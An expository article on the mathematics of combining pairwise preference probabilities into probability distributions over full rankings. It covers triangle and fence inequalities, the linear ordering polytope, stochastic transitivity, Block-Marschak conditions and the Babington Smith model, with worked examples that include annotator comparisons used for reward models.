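# Combining pairwise preference probabilities into probabilities over full rankings

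## What are pairwise and ranking probabilities, and what links them?

In a pairwise comparison, people see two items and say which one they prefer. Psychologists use this method to study choice, and companies that train language models use it to find out which of two answers people like better. It yields probabilities about pairs, such as a 70% chance that a randomly chosen person prefers answer A to answer B. To know how likely a person is to rank A first, B second and C last, we need probabilities over full rankings, which are harder to obtain.

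Suppose annotators judge three answers to the same prompt, A, B and C, by looking at two at a time and picking the one they prefer. They prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and A to C four times in five. A researcher wants the probability of each of the six possible orders, perhaps to find out how many annotators think C is the best. The three figures don't determine these probabilities, even though they cover every pair.

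### Two kinds of probability

The pairwise probability p(A,B) is the probability that someone prefers A to B "if only that comparison were to be made" (Marden, 2017, *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*). If annotators cannot declare a tie, then p(A,B) + p(B,A) = 1, so each pair needs only one number.

A ranking distribution assigns a probability to every complete order of the items. P(ABC) is the probability of the order with A first, B second and C third. Three items have six orders (ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA), and n items have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The six probabilities can take any values that are not negative and sum to one. For example, each order could have probability 1/6, or ABC could have probability 1. The probability of any broader event is the sum of the probabilities of the orders in which it occurs, so the probability that A comes first is P(ABC) + P(ACB).

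### From rankings down to pairs

In three of the six orders A stands above B. Add up their probabilities and the result is the probability that A ranks above B. For the three pairs this gives:

- p(A,B) = P(ABC) + P(ACB) + P(CAB)
- p(B,C) = P(ABC) + P(BAC) + P(BCA)
- p(A,C) = P(ABC) + P(ACB) + P(BAC)

Clémençon and Irurozki (2026), in *Beyond Kemeny Medians*, call such a sum a pairwise marginal of the ranking distribution. For any number of items, it is the total probability of all the orders that place A above B.

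Suppose fifteen annotators each have a fixed ranking of A, B and C. Eight rank them ABC, two ACB, two BAC and three CBA. Then A is above B for 8 + 2 = 10 of the fifteen, B is above C for 8 + 2 = 10, and A is above C for 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, which gives the probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 from above. Pairwise probabilities can always be calculated from a ranking distribution in this way, since every ranking distribution has exactly one pairwise marginal for each pair.

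The left side of each equation describes what people choose when they see two items, and the right side describes what a ranking of all three implies. The two sides are equal only if we assume a theory about how people choose. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) describes such a theory, in which a person has some complete ranking in mind at any moment and answers a question about a pair according to that ranking. If a person would judge A and B differently once C was also available, the theory is wrong about that person and the sums need not match the choices.

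### From pairs up to rankings

Researchers usually know the pairwise probabilities and want the ranking probabilities. They then need to determine whether any distribution over rankings has the observed pairwise probabilities as its marginals, whether only one does, and, if several do, which rule to use to choose among them.

Some sets of pairwise probabilities cannot come from any probability distribution over rankings. If everybody preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking could reproduce even one person's answers, so no mixture of rankings could reproduce the group's. Marden mentions a less extreme example, with p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.95 and p(A,C) = 0.1. Each of these probabilities is valid on its own, but no single distribution over rankings can produce all three. A set of pairwise probabilities is called ranking-consistent if some distribution over rankings produces it. For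 three items, this happens exactly when the set satisfies the triangle inequalities, which place two bounds on the sum p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A).

The figures 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 pass, because the fifteen annotators above produce them. But a different group of fifteen produces them as well:

| Order | Annotators in group 1 | Annotators in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 8 | 5 |
| ACB | 2 | 5 |
| BAC | 2 | 2 |
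| BCA | 0 | 3 |
| CAB | 0 | 0 |
| CBA | 3 | 0 |

In group 2, A ranks above B for 5 + 5 = 10 annotators, B above C for 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, and A above C for 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. These totals are the same as in group 1, yet three of the fifteen annotators in group 1 rank C first and none in group 2 do. Collecting more pairwise comparisons would not distinguish the groups, because even with a million annotators in the same proportions, the pairwise results would be identical.

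With n items, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities to observe, one for each pair. But a distribution over rankings has n! − 1 free probabilities, because there are n! possible orders and their probabilities must sum to one.

| Items | Pairwise probabilities | Free ranking probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 23 |
| 5 | 10 | 119 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,799 |

With two items the two levels coincide. With three, the researcher has three equations for five unknowns, which leaves two numbers free to vary within the limits that non-negativity sets. With five items 109 numbers have no equation to pin them down. (A surplus of unknowns does not guarantee a solution, since the equations may only have solutions in which some ranking gets a negative probability. That is what happens with Marden's table.)

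When several ranking distributions fit the same pairwise probabilities, a researcher who wants just one has to add an assumption, usually a model with few parameters. The Plackett-Luce model, for example, builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the best remaining item at each step. Such models typically have about as many parameters as there are items, as Clémençon and Irurozki point out, which makes them easy to estimate but also rigid. The two researchers consider them too limited when the rankings in a population differ widely. Groups 1 and 2 have the same pairwise probabilities but different ranking distributions, so any rule that uses only the pairwise probabilities must return the same distribution for both and be wrong about at least one.

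### One person's varying choice, or many people's settled ones

"70% prefer A to B" can mean that 70 people in 100 firmly prefer A and the other 30 firmly prefer B, or that one person, asked repeatedly, picks A seven times in ten. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) calls these the interpersonal and intrapersonal perspectives. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), a paper on choices between lotteries, calls them preference heterogeneity and random preferences.

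The formula for the marginals is the same whether the probabilities describe a population or one person. P(ABC) = 0.4 can mean that 40% of a population rank the items in the order ABC, or that one person ranks them that way 40% of the time. The two are measured differently, because measuring one person's probabilities requires repeating the question. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, a study of people with injuries to part of the frontal lobes, used five items in each category, which makes ten pairs, and collected up to fifteen choices from each person on every pair. It then tested whether the resulting percentages could come from someone who always has a complete ranking in mind but whose ranking changes from one moment to the next.

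Language models do not need such repetition. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) asked models to choose between two gambles. They read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output probabilities for the first token, the first unit of text in its reply, and applied the same marginal formula to these probabilities. They say they are testing how consistent the output is, not trying to recover a thought process.

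Annotation data usually mixes disagreement between people with inconsistency in each person's own judgments. If each of 100 annotators judges a pair once, a 70% preference for one answer could mean that 70 people firmly prefer it and 30 firmly prefer the other, or that all 100 waver and have a 70% chance of choosing it. Only asking the same people repeatedly could distinguish these cases. The difference matters a lot when choosing one answer to show everyone, because showing the majority answer goes against the firm preference of 30 people in the first case and of nobody in the second.

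### Random utility, strengths and rewards

Several models explain where pairwise probabilities might come from, and the broadest is the random utility model. Each item receives a random value, and the person ranks the items by these values. The probability of choosing A over B is then the probability that A's value exceeds B's, as *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) states for choices between two alternatives. If the values may depend on one another in any way, the model adds no restriction beyond ranking-consistency. Drawing values and sorting the items by them produces a ranking. Conversely, any ranking distribution can be reproduced by drawing a ranking from it and assigning the values 3, 2 and 1 from the top down.

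The Bradley-Terry model assumes a good deal more. It gives each item one fixed positive number, its strength v, and sets

p(A,B) = v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)).

Let A have strength 4, B strength 2 and C strength 1. Then p(A,B) = 4/6 = 2/3, p(B,C) = 2/3 and p(A,C) = 4/5, the three figures from the beginning. Only the ratios of the strengths matter, so 40, 20 and 10 would give the same result. The model therefore has n − 1 free numbers, while the table of pairs has n(n − 1)/2. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that this reduction makes the model less expressive.

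The Bradley-Terry model limits which pairwise probabilities can occur together. With three items, suppose the odds on A against B are 2 to 1, and so are the odds on B against C. Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain, so the odds on A against C must be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the annotators had preferred A to C only 70% of the time, no three strengths would have fitted exactly, but many distributions over rankings would have.

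It is often more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength. If v = exp(r), the formula becomes

p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. It equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. In the example r(A) is about 1.39, r(B) about 0.69 and r(C) is 0. A leads B by the same margin by which B leads C, which is why those two pairs share the probability 2/3.

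Reward models apply this formula in machine learning. A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score r. Its developers fit it to human comparisons so that the logistic function of the difference between two scores matches how often annotators prefer one answer to the other. Unlike the original model, which assigns strengths only to a fixed list of items that people have compared, a reward model can also score answers that no annotator has seen. Fang and colleagues give this as the reason for learning one shared function.

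### A short history

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that each item has a random, unobserved value, which he modeled with a normal distribution, and that people's judgments follow the order of these values. At almost the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out what is now the Bradley-Terry formula to rate chess players. Fang and colleagues date his paper to 1929, while *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently found the formula again in 1952, and it was named after them. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived it from his choice axiom, under which the relative odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. The axiom covers choices from sets of any size, and in 1975 Robin Plackett presented the ranking distribution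 that follows from it as a model of a horse race, with a probability for every possible finishing order.

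## Which pairwise probabilities can come from a distribution over rankings?

For three items, we can find which pairwise probabilities are possible by counting how many of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" are true in each ranking. They cannot all be true, because A would then be above itself, and they cannot all be false, because the reversed statements would also put A above itself. Two are true in the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and one is true in ACB, BAC and CBA.

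Suppose some ranking distribution has p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) as its pairwise marginals. When we add these three numbers, each order contributes its own probability once for every statement it makes true. All six orders contribute at least once, which gives a total of one, and ABC, BCA and CAB contribute a second time:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) = 1 + P(ABC) + P(BCA) + P(CAB).

The three probabilities on the right add up to something between zero and one, so

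1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2.

These are the triangle inequalities for A, B and C. Marden's table violates them, since 0.9 + 0.95 + 0.9 = 2.75. The table with strengths 4, 2 and 1 gives 2/3 + 2/3 + 1/5 = 23/15, which is within the bounds. In every distribution over rankings that matches this table, ABC, BCA and CAB have a total probability of 8/15. In group 1, all eight annotators who gave one of these three rankings chose ABC, while in group 2 five chose ABC and three chose BCA.

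The name comes from another way of writing the same condition. If we replace p(B,C) by 1 − p(C,B) and p(C,A) by 1 − p(A,C), the upper bound turns into

p(A,B) ≤ p(A,C) + p(C,B),

which is the form that Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta (2024), in *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders*, use. It resembles the rule that the direct distance between two towns is never longer than a detour through a third. The reason is easy to see: anyone who ranks A above B must put C somewhere, and wherever C goes, either A is above C or C is above B. The lower bound gives the same inequality with A and B exchanged.

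Every ranking-consistent table satisfies the inequalities, and for three items the converse also holds. We can show this by plotting p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) as a point in a unit cube. Six of the cube's eight corners are rankings (ABC, for instance, is (1, 1, 0)), and the other two, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), are the two circles. The triangle inequalities cut off these two corners along planes that pass through the corners next to them, leaving a solid whose only corners are the six rankings. Any point in that solid is a weighted average of its corners, and the weights are the ranking probabilities we need.

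### How strong can a cycle be?

If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.9 each, the sum is 2.7, which exceeds the limit of 2, so no distribution over rankings fits. If each probability is 2/3, the sum is exactly 2 and only one distribution fits, which gives ABC, BCA and CAB probability 1/3 each. It fits because A is above B in ABC and CAB, B is above C in ABC and BCA, and C is above A in BCA and CAB. It is the only one because a sum of 2 requires ACB, BAC and CBA to have probability 0. BCA is then the only remaining ranking with B above A, so its probability must be 1/3, and the same reasoning applies to ABC and CAB.

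Two thirds is therefore the limit for a three-item cycle whose links are equally strong. Longer cycles can have stronger links, because a ranking can agree with all but one link, however long the cycle is. For example, ten items in a circle give ten rankings, each starting at a different item and following the circle. If these rankings are equally likely, every link has probability 0.9.

### Six items

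With more than three items, every trio must satisfy the triangle inequalities. Dridi proved in 1980 that these inequalities are sufficient for up to five items but not for six or more. Totschnig and colleagues trace the problem to work by Guilbaud and Marschak in the 1950s. In 1978, Cohen and Falmagne wrote a manuscript whose title refers to a counterexample to a conjecture of Marschak.

A failure is easy to construct with six items, a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 and b3, where each a is the partner of the b with the same number. People always prefer each b to the two a's that are not its partner, so b1 is always above a2 and a3, for example. They split evenly on the other nine pairs.

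Every trio passes. The table contains only the probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1, so the sum for a trio can exceed 2 only if at least two of its three probabilities equal 1. Because the three comparisons run in a circle, two certain preferences would form a chain, with x above y and y above z, so y would win one certain comparison and lose another. But in every certain comparison, one of the b's beats one of the a's, so no item does both. A sum below 1 would need the same kind of chain in the opposite direction.

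A ranking can place at most one of the a's above its own partner. For example, if a ranking had both a1 above b1 and a2 above b2, it would have to run a1, b1, a2, b2 and then a1 again, which is impossible, because b1 is always above a2 and b2 is always above a1. The probabilities of a1 above b1, a2 above b2 and a3 above b3 can therefore add up to at most 1. In the table they add up to 1.5, so no distribution over rankings produces the table.

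A table can be inconsistent in the same way even if none of its preferences are certain. Six of the example's nine statements put a b above an a that is not its partner, and the other three put an a above its partner. No ranking makes more than seven of the nine true, so in a ranking-consistent table their probabilities add up to at most 7. In the example they add up to 7.5, and they would still add up to 7.2 if the six certain preferences had probability 0.95 instead.

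Mathematicians call this condition a fence inequality, and there are larger versions with more partners. Cohen and Falmagne found them, as did Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt independently in 1985, according to *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes*. Satisfying the larger versions still doesn't guarantee that the probabilities come from a distribution over rankings. In *A necessary but insufficient condition for the stochastic binary choice problem*, Gilboa (1990) generalized Cohen and Falmagne's conditions and gave a counterexample showing that his conditions, theirs and a further set by Fishburn are all insufficient. *A game theoretic approach to the binary stochastic choice problem* derives conditions that cover both Cohen and Falmagne's and Fishburn's, and *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* (2005) places the whole fence family within one class of inequalities. In 2024 Totschnig and colleagues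 still listed a concise characterization as an open problem.

### The geometry behind the conditions

The cube has a counterpart for any number of items, n. A table of pairwise probabilities is a point with n(n − 1)/2 coordinates, one for each pair, and a single ranking is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. A ranking distribution puts a weight on each of the n! ranking points, and its pairwise marginals are the coordinates of their weighted average. The ranking-consistent tables are therefore exactly the weighted averages of the ranking points. Together they form the linear ordering polytope (a polytope is a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions).

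Each of its flat sides, called facets, corresponds to one inequality that any complete list must include. For three items there are eight such inequalities. Six keep the probabilities between 0 and 1, and two are the triangle inequalities. The table below compares the number of facets, which *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* compiles from earlier computations, with the number of inequalities of these two types.

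| Items | Rankings (corners) | Facets | 0-to-1 bounds and triangle inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 720 | 910 | 70 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 87,472 | 112 |
| 8 | 40,320 | at least 488,602,996 | 168 |

The last two columns agree for up to five items, as Dridi's theorem implies. With six items there are 840 further conditions, of which 120 are copies of the fence inequality with the items relabelled. For eight items there is only a lower bound, and Davis-Stober and colleagues know of no complete list for any number of items above seven.

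Each of these conditions can take the same form as the fence inequality. For any list of statements such as "x is above y", with repeats allowed, the probabilities must add up to no more than the largest number of those statements that a single ranking can make true. McFadden and Richter proved that a table which passes this test for every list is ranking-consistent, and Stoye (2019), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, reduces the proof to one paragraph. If a table lies outside the solid, some plane separates it from all the corners, and the plane's coefficients, scaled up to whole numbers, give a list of statements on which the table fails the test.

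### Testing a table

A researcher can test a particular table without the list of facets by searching for the ranking probabilities directly. The requirements on them are all linear, so a standard linear programming solver can do the search. It finds either ranking probabilities that match the table or an inequality that every ranking satisfies and the table violates, which proves that no such probabilities exist. The six-item table above gives 720 unknowns and 16 equations (one for each pair and one making the probabilities sum to 1), which a solver can handle almost instantly.

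The difficulty is that n! grows so fast that 15 items have about 1.3 trillion rankings. Davis-Stober and colleagues reduce the problem by restating it as one about flow through a network. For rankings, the network can have one node for every set of items, including the empty set, and an arrow wherever adding a single item turns one set into another. Each path from the empty set to the full set adds the items one at a time, which gives a ranking if we read them as best first. If one unit of flow divides among the paths, the share on each path is the probability of its ranking, and p(A,B) is the total flow on the arrows that add A to a set without B.

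The unknowns are now the flows on the arrows. There are n × 2^(n − 1) of them, which is 1,024 for eight items, 5,120 for ten and 245,760 for fifteen. This number roughly doubles with each new item, but it stays manageable for much larger n than n! does.

*Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* gives a strong reason to doubt that anyone will discover a short list of conditions that works for any number of items. Finding the ranking that disagrees with a given collection of rankings on the fewest pairs in total amounts to minimizing a linear function over the linear ordering polytope. This task is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. A complete list of conditions whose length grew only as a power of n would supply such a method, so unless P = NP, every complete list grows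 faster than that. A very long list with a regular pattern is still possible, though nobody has found one.

### Comparison with stochastic transitivity

Psychologists and economists often test a different set of conditions on pairwise probabilities. If a person with a fixed ranking prefers A to B and B to C, that person prefers A to C, and stochastic transitivity carries this idea over to probabilities. It applies whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least one half, and it comes in three strengths:

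- weak stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least one half;
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C);
- strong stochastic transitivity requires p(A,C) to be at least the larger of the two.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) defines the moderate form slightly more strictly, letting p(A,C) equal the smaller of the other two probabilities only if all three are equal. According to the paper, no finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions.

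The triangle inequalities also imply that p(A,C) is at least p(A,B) + p(B,C) − 1. The table shows the lowest value of p(A,C) that each condition allows.

| p(A,B) and p(B,C) | Triangle inequalities | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2/3 and 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Neither the triangle inequalities nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The cycle of 2/3 preferences violates weak stochastic transitivity because p(A,C) = 1/3, yet it comes from a distribution over rankings. Conversely, p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.95 and p(A,C) = 0.55 satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but violate the triangle inequalities, because p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) = 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.45 = 2.35, which exceeds the limit of 2. In a population of people with fixed rankings, at most 5% could place B above A and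 at most 5% could place C above B. At least 90% would then rank the items ABC, so p(A,C) would have to be at least 0.9.

Moderate transitivity, and therefore strong transitivity, implies the triangle inequalities, which require the sum p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) to lie between 1 and 2 for any three items. If two of these probabilities are below one half, the sum is below 2. Otherwise at least two are one half or more, and we can label the items so that these are p(A,B) and p(B,C). By moderate transitivity, p(A,C) is at least the smaller of them, so p(C,A) is at most one minus the smaller. The sum is then at most one plus the larger, which is at most 2. The same argument shows that the sum in the opposite direction, p(B,A) + p(C,B) + p(A,C), is at most 2. The two sums add up to 3, so each is at least 1.

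Together with Dridi's theorem, this means that every moderately transitive table with up to five items is ranking-consistent. This is no longer true at six items. He and Natenzon adapt an example by de Souza that has the same six certain preferences as the counterexample above. They move the nine even splits slightly away from one half to make the table moderately transitive. In one version, the probabilities that the three a's are above their partners are 0.52, 0.44 and 0.44, which add up to 1.4, while a ranking distribution allows at most 1.

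It makes sense that the two kinds of condition come apart, because they belong to different accounts of choice. He and Natenzon prove that moderate transitivity holds exactly when the pairwise probabilities follow a formula of the form

p(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B)),

where u is the value of an item, d is a distance that measures how different two items are, and F is an increasing function with F(−x) = 1 − F(x). In this account everybody shares one scale of value, and people choose less reliably when the items are hard to compare. A ranking distribution needs no common scale at all, and people whose rankings are completely opposed can belong to the same population. A researcher who finds that data break weak transitivity has therefore not shown that anybody's preferences are inconsistent. Whether real choices meet either kind of condition is a separate matter, which experiments have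 to settle.

### One table, many distributions

Groups 1 and 2 share a table but not a distribution. The simplest case of this kind is the one in which people split evenly on every pair. If half of them rank the items ABC and half CBA, then each item is above each other item half the time. The same holds if all six orders have probability 1/6. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, gives a further population with the same table, in which half rank the items ACB and half BCA. The three populations differ a great deal on which item is best:

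| Population | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half ABC, half CBA | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All six orders equally | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Half ACB, half BCA | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

For three items, Sprumont shows that several distributions fit a table in the interior of the solid, but only one fits a table on its surface. A table is on the surface when one of its probabilities is 0 or 1, or when the sum round the circle is exactly 1 or 2. The 2/3 cycle has a sum of 2, so only one distribution fits it.

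The table with strengths 4, 2 and 1 is in the interior, but it limits how many people can rank each item first. Anyone who ranks C first also prefers C to A, so at most 1/5 rank C first. For the same reason, at most 1/3 rank B first and at most 2/3 rank A first. Since the three shares add up to one, at least 1 − 1/3 − 1/5 = 7/15 must rank A first and at least 1 − 2/3 − 1/5 = 2/15 must rank B first, while the share for C may be zero. Groups 1 and 2 are at opposite ends of the range for C. A company that wants to know how many annotators rank a given answer first may get only a range like this from pairwise comparisons.

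### Rules for choosing from larger sets

Sprumont considers what to do about this when a group has voted only on pairs and must now choose from a larger set. He studies rules that take a ranking-consistent table and give the probability of choosing each item from any set that contains it. For pairs, these probabilities must equal the vote shares, so if 70% prefer A to B, the rule chooses A from those two with probability 0.7.

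He mainly looks at rules whose choices could come from a ranking distribution, meaning that the probability of choosing an item from a set is the probability that it ranks highest in that set. Some sensible-looking rules fail this condition, including an existing proposal that chooses each item in proportion to the total of its pairwise shares. If every voter ranks the items ABC, this rule chooses A from the three with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, although no voter ranks B first.

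Some rules do pass, including several that treat all items alike. One of these averages the choice probabilities implied by all the ranking distributions that fit the table. But suppose we also require that when a country has two districts of equal size, its choice probabilities are the average of the districts'. If everybody in one district ranks the items ABC and everybody in the other ranks them CBA, the country should choose A and C with probability 1/2 each. If the districts instead rank them ACB and BCA, it should choose A and B with probability 1/2 each. Both cases produce the same table, with even splits on every pair, so a rule that uses only the table must give the same answer in both. Sprumont concludes that with three or more items, no rule can satisfy this averaging requirement and also choose everybody's favourite when all voters agree.

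His other impossibility result, which is more surprising, uses four items to show that no rule can have both of two properties one might expect. The first is that choices among A, B and C depend only on how people compare A, B and C. The second is regularity, which means that adding an item to a set never raises the probability of choosing an item already there. Suppose A, B and C split evenly against one another, and D beats B and C with probability 0.9 each but beats A with probability only 0.4. By regularity, the probability of choosing B from all four items is at most 0.1, because that is B's probability against D alone. Likewise, the probability is at most 0.1 for C and at most 0.4 for D. A's probability is therefore at least 0.4, and by regularity it stays at least 0.4 when D is removed. The same argument works with B or C in A's place, without changing the comparisons among A, B and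 C. If only those comparisons mattered, each of the three items would have a probability of at least 0.4, so their probabilities would sum to at least 1.2 instead of 1.

If people's choices come from rankings, how they compare A, B and C with D can be informative about their choices among A, B and C. A researcher who has those comparisons and leaves them out discards relevant information.

*On the Multiplicative Inequality* (McCausland and Marley, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Sprumont that any table of pairwise probabilities satisfying the triangle inequalities can be extended to choice probabilities for all larger sets without violating regularity. This holds even with more than five items. The pairwise probabilities in the six-item counterexample are therefore consistent with regularity, even though no distribution over rankings produces them.

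Another way to deal with the ambiguity is to rule out some rankings in advance. If we knew that nobody ranks A last, only ABC, ACB, BAC and CAB would remain, and only one distribution would fit the table with strengths 4, 2 and 1. Out of fifteen annotators, five would rank ABC, two ACB, five BAC and three CAB. Sprumont describes a family of such restrictions for any number of items. With four or more items, several distributions may still fit, but they all give the same probability of choosing each item from any set. However, the restriction has to come from knowledge of the subject, because the pairwise data could rarely establish it.

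### When choices from larger sets are available too

If people also choose their favourite from larger sets, the question of which data can come from a ranking distribution has a complete answer. Write f(A) for the probability of choosing A from all three items. If the choices come from a ranking distribution, then

- f(A) is the probability that A is first;
- p(A,B) − f(A) is the probability that A is above B but not first, which is P(CAB);
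- 1 − p(A,B) − p(A,C) + f(A) is the probability that A is last.

None of these can be negative, and neither can the corresponding expressions for B and C. In general, for any set of items S and any item x in S, we can calculate the probability that everything outside S ranks above x and everything else in S ranks below it. We start with the probability of choosing x from S, subtract the probabilities of choosing x from each set that adds one item to S, add those for each set that adds two, and so on. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that every such expression must be non-negative if the choices come from a distribution over rankings. Falmagne proved in 1978 that this condition is also sufficient, for any number of items.

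In the network described earlier, each Block-Marschak expression is the flow on one arrow, the one that adds x once all the items outside S are in place. Choice probabilities from sets of every size therefore determine each flow, while pairwise probabilities determine only sums of flows. With eight items, there are 1,024 Block-Marschak conditions, compared with at least 488,602,996 conditions for pairwise probabilities alone. Checking them takes more data, because a researcher has to collect choices from all 247 sets of two or more items, not just the 28 pairs.

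With three items, the extra data are enough to recover the whole distribution. When annotators are asked for the best of all three answers, 3 of the 15 in group 1 choose C and nobody in group 2 does, so this one additional question distinguishes the groups. Since P(BCA) = p(C,A) − f(C), P(BCA) is 3/15 − 3/15 = 0 in group 1 and 3/15 − 0 = 3/15 in group 2.

With four items, knowing the choice probabilities for every set may not be enough to determine the distribution over rankings. Suppose half of one population ranks the items ABCD and half BADC, while half of another ranks them ABDC and half BACD. In both populations, people split evenly between A and B and between C and D, and always prefer A and B to C and D, so the probability of choosing any item from any set is the same. If people also say which of the four items is worst, the populations can be told apart, because those who rank A first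 rank D last in the first population and C last in the second. Colonius has extended Falmagne's theorem to data of this kind, in which people choose both the best and the worst item from each set.

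## Why does multiplying pairwise probabilities go wrong?

With the figures 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, multiplying pairwise probabilities does not produce a distribution over rankings, whether we use only the adjacent pairs in each order or all three pairs. Using adjacent pairs, the estimate of P(ABC) is p(A,B) × p(B,C). Using all three, it is p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(A,C). Over the six orders, the estimates from adjacent pairs add up to more than one, and those from all three pairs add up to less than one.

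| Order | Product over neighbouring pairs | Product over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 20/45 | 16/45 |
| ACB | 12/45 | 8/45 |
| BAC | 12/45 | 8/45 |
| BCA | 6/45 | 2/45 |
| CAB | 6/45 | 2/45 |
| CBA | 5/45 | 1/45 |
| Total | 61/45 | 37/45 |

If people split evenly on every pair, each of the six orders gets 1/4 from the first rule and 1/8 from the second, so the totals are 1.5 and 0.75 instead of 1. The errors are much larger for longer lists. With ten evenly matched items, the first total is about 7,088 and the second is about one ten-millionth.

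Dividing by the total would make either column sum to one, but the neighbouring-pairs product can also rank the orders strangely. Suppose p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.6 and p(A,C) is 0.95. Majorities agree with ABC on every pair, yet this product gives ABC 0.36 and ACB and BAC 0.38 each. This happens because the product includes the near-unanimous preference for A over C only when A and C are neighbours, as they are in ACB and BAC.

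### Where the totals come from

Suppose we ask three randomly chosen annotators to compare one pair each: A with B, B with C, and A with C. Their answers are independent, so multiplying the pairwise probabilities is correct here, but the answers may not form a ranking. Of the eight possible combinations, six match a ranking and two are cycles. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5 = 4/45, and the opposite cycle has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5 = 4/45. Together they account for the 8/45 missing from the all-pairs total.

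The neighbouring-pairs product leaves out one of the three annotators. Its entry for ABC, 20/45, is the probability that the first two prefer A to B and B to C, whatever the third prefers. That 20/45 consists of 16/45 where the third prefers A to C, so the answers form the ranking ABC, and 4/45 where the third prefers C to A, so they form a cycle. The same cycle is included in the entries for BCA and CAB. Each cycle is therefore counted three times, and the entries sum to 37/45 + 3 × 8/45 = 61/45.

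A single annotator with a ranking in mind cannot answer in a cycle, so that person's answers are dependent. The correct way to multiply is

P(ABC) = p(A,B) × (the share who rank B above C among those who rank A above B).

Only two factors are needed, because everyone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. In group 1 from the first section, ten of the fifteen annotators rank A above B, and eight of these ten rank B above C, so P(ABC) = 10/15 × 8/10 = 8/15. In group 2, the second factor is 5/10, so P(ABC) = 1/3. The neighbouring-pairs product uses 2/3 as the second factor and gets 4/9, which is wrong for both groups. The correct second factor is the proportion who rank B above C among annotators who rank A above B, which the table of pairwise probabilities doesn't include.

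### The Babington Smith model

The most direct repair is to divide each ranking's all-pairs product by the sum of these products over all six rankings. P(ABC) becomes 16/45 ÷ 37/45 = 16/37, and the six probabilities now sum to one. This is the Babington Smith model, named after the statistician who proposed it in 1950.

Marden describes a procedure that would produce this distribution. A person compares every pair independently, using the given pairwise probabilities. If the answers form a ranking, the person reports it. If they contain a cycle, the person discards all of them and starts again. In the running example, an attempt produces a ranking with probability 37/45, and when it does, the ranking is ABC with probability 16/37. *Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2011), a study of how Europeans get their scientific knowledge, similarly converts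 each respondent's ranking into a pattern of pairwise comparisons and admits only transitive patterns, because a ranking task cannot produce any others.

The procedure is an implausible account of how people rank things. El Mesaoudi-Paul, Hüllermeier and Busa-Fekete (2018), in *Ranking Distributions based on Noisy Sorting*, doubt that anyone repeats the full set of comparisons until the results are consistent with one another, especially as most repetitions would be futile. With ten evenly matched items, a person would need an average of 9.7 million attempts, each with 45 comparisons.

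A more practical problem is that the model changes the probabilities it started from. The annotators' figure for A over B was 2/3, but the orders with A above B now add up to 16/37 + 8/37 + 2/37 = 26/37, or about 0.703. The probability of B over C rises by the same amount, and that of A over C rises from 0.8 to about 0.865. This happens because the model discards cycles. Before discarding, the outcomes with A over B have a total probability of 30/45 and those with B over A have 15/45. Each total includes one cycle with probability 4/45, so removing the cycles changes the odds from 30:15 to 26:11.

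The change can be much larger. The Babington Smith model can be applied even to Marden's inconsistent table, with p(A,B) = 0.9, p(B,C) = 0.95 and p(A,C) = 0.1. About 77% of attempts end in a cycle. Among the rest, A is above B only 57% of the time, although 90% of people prefer A when shown only those two. A researcher who runs the calculation without first checking the triangle inequalities gets a valid distribution with no sign that it contradicts the data.

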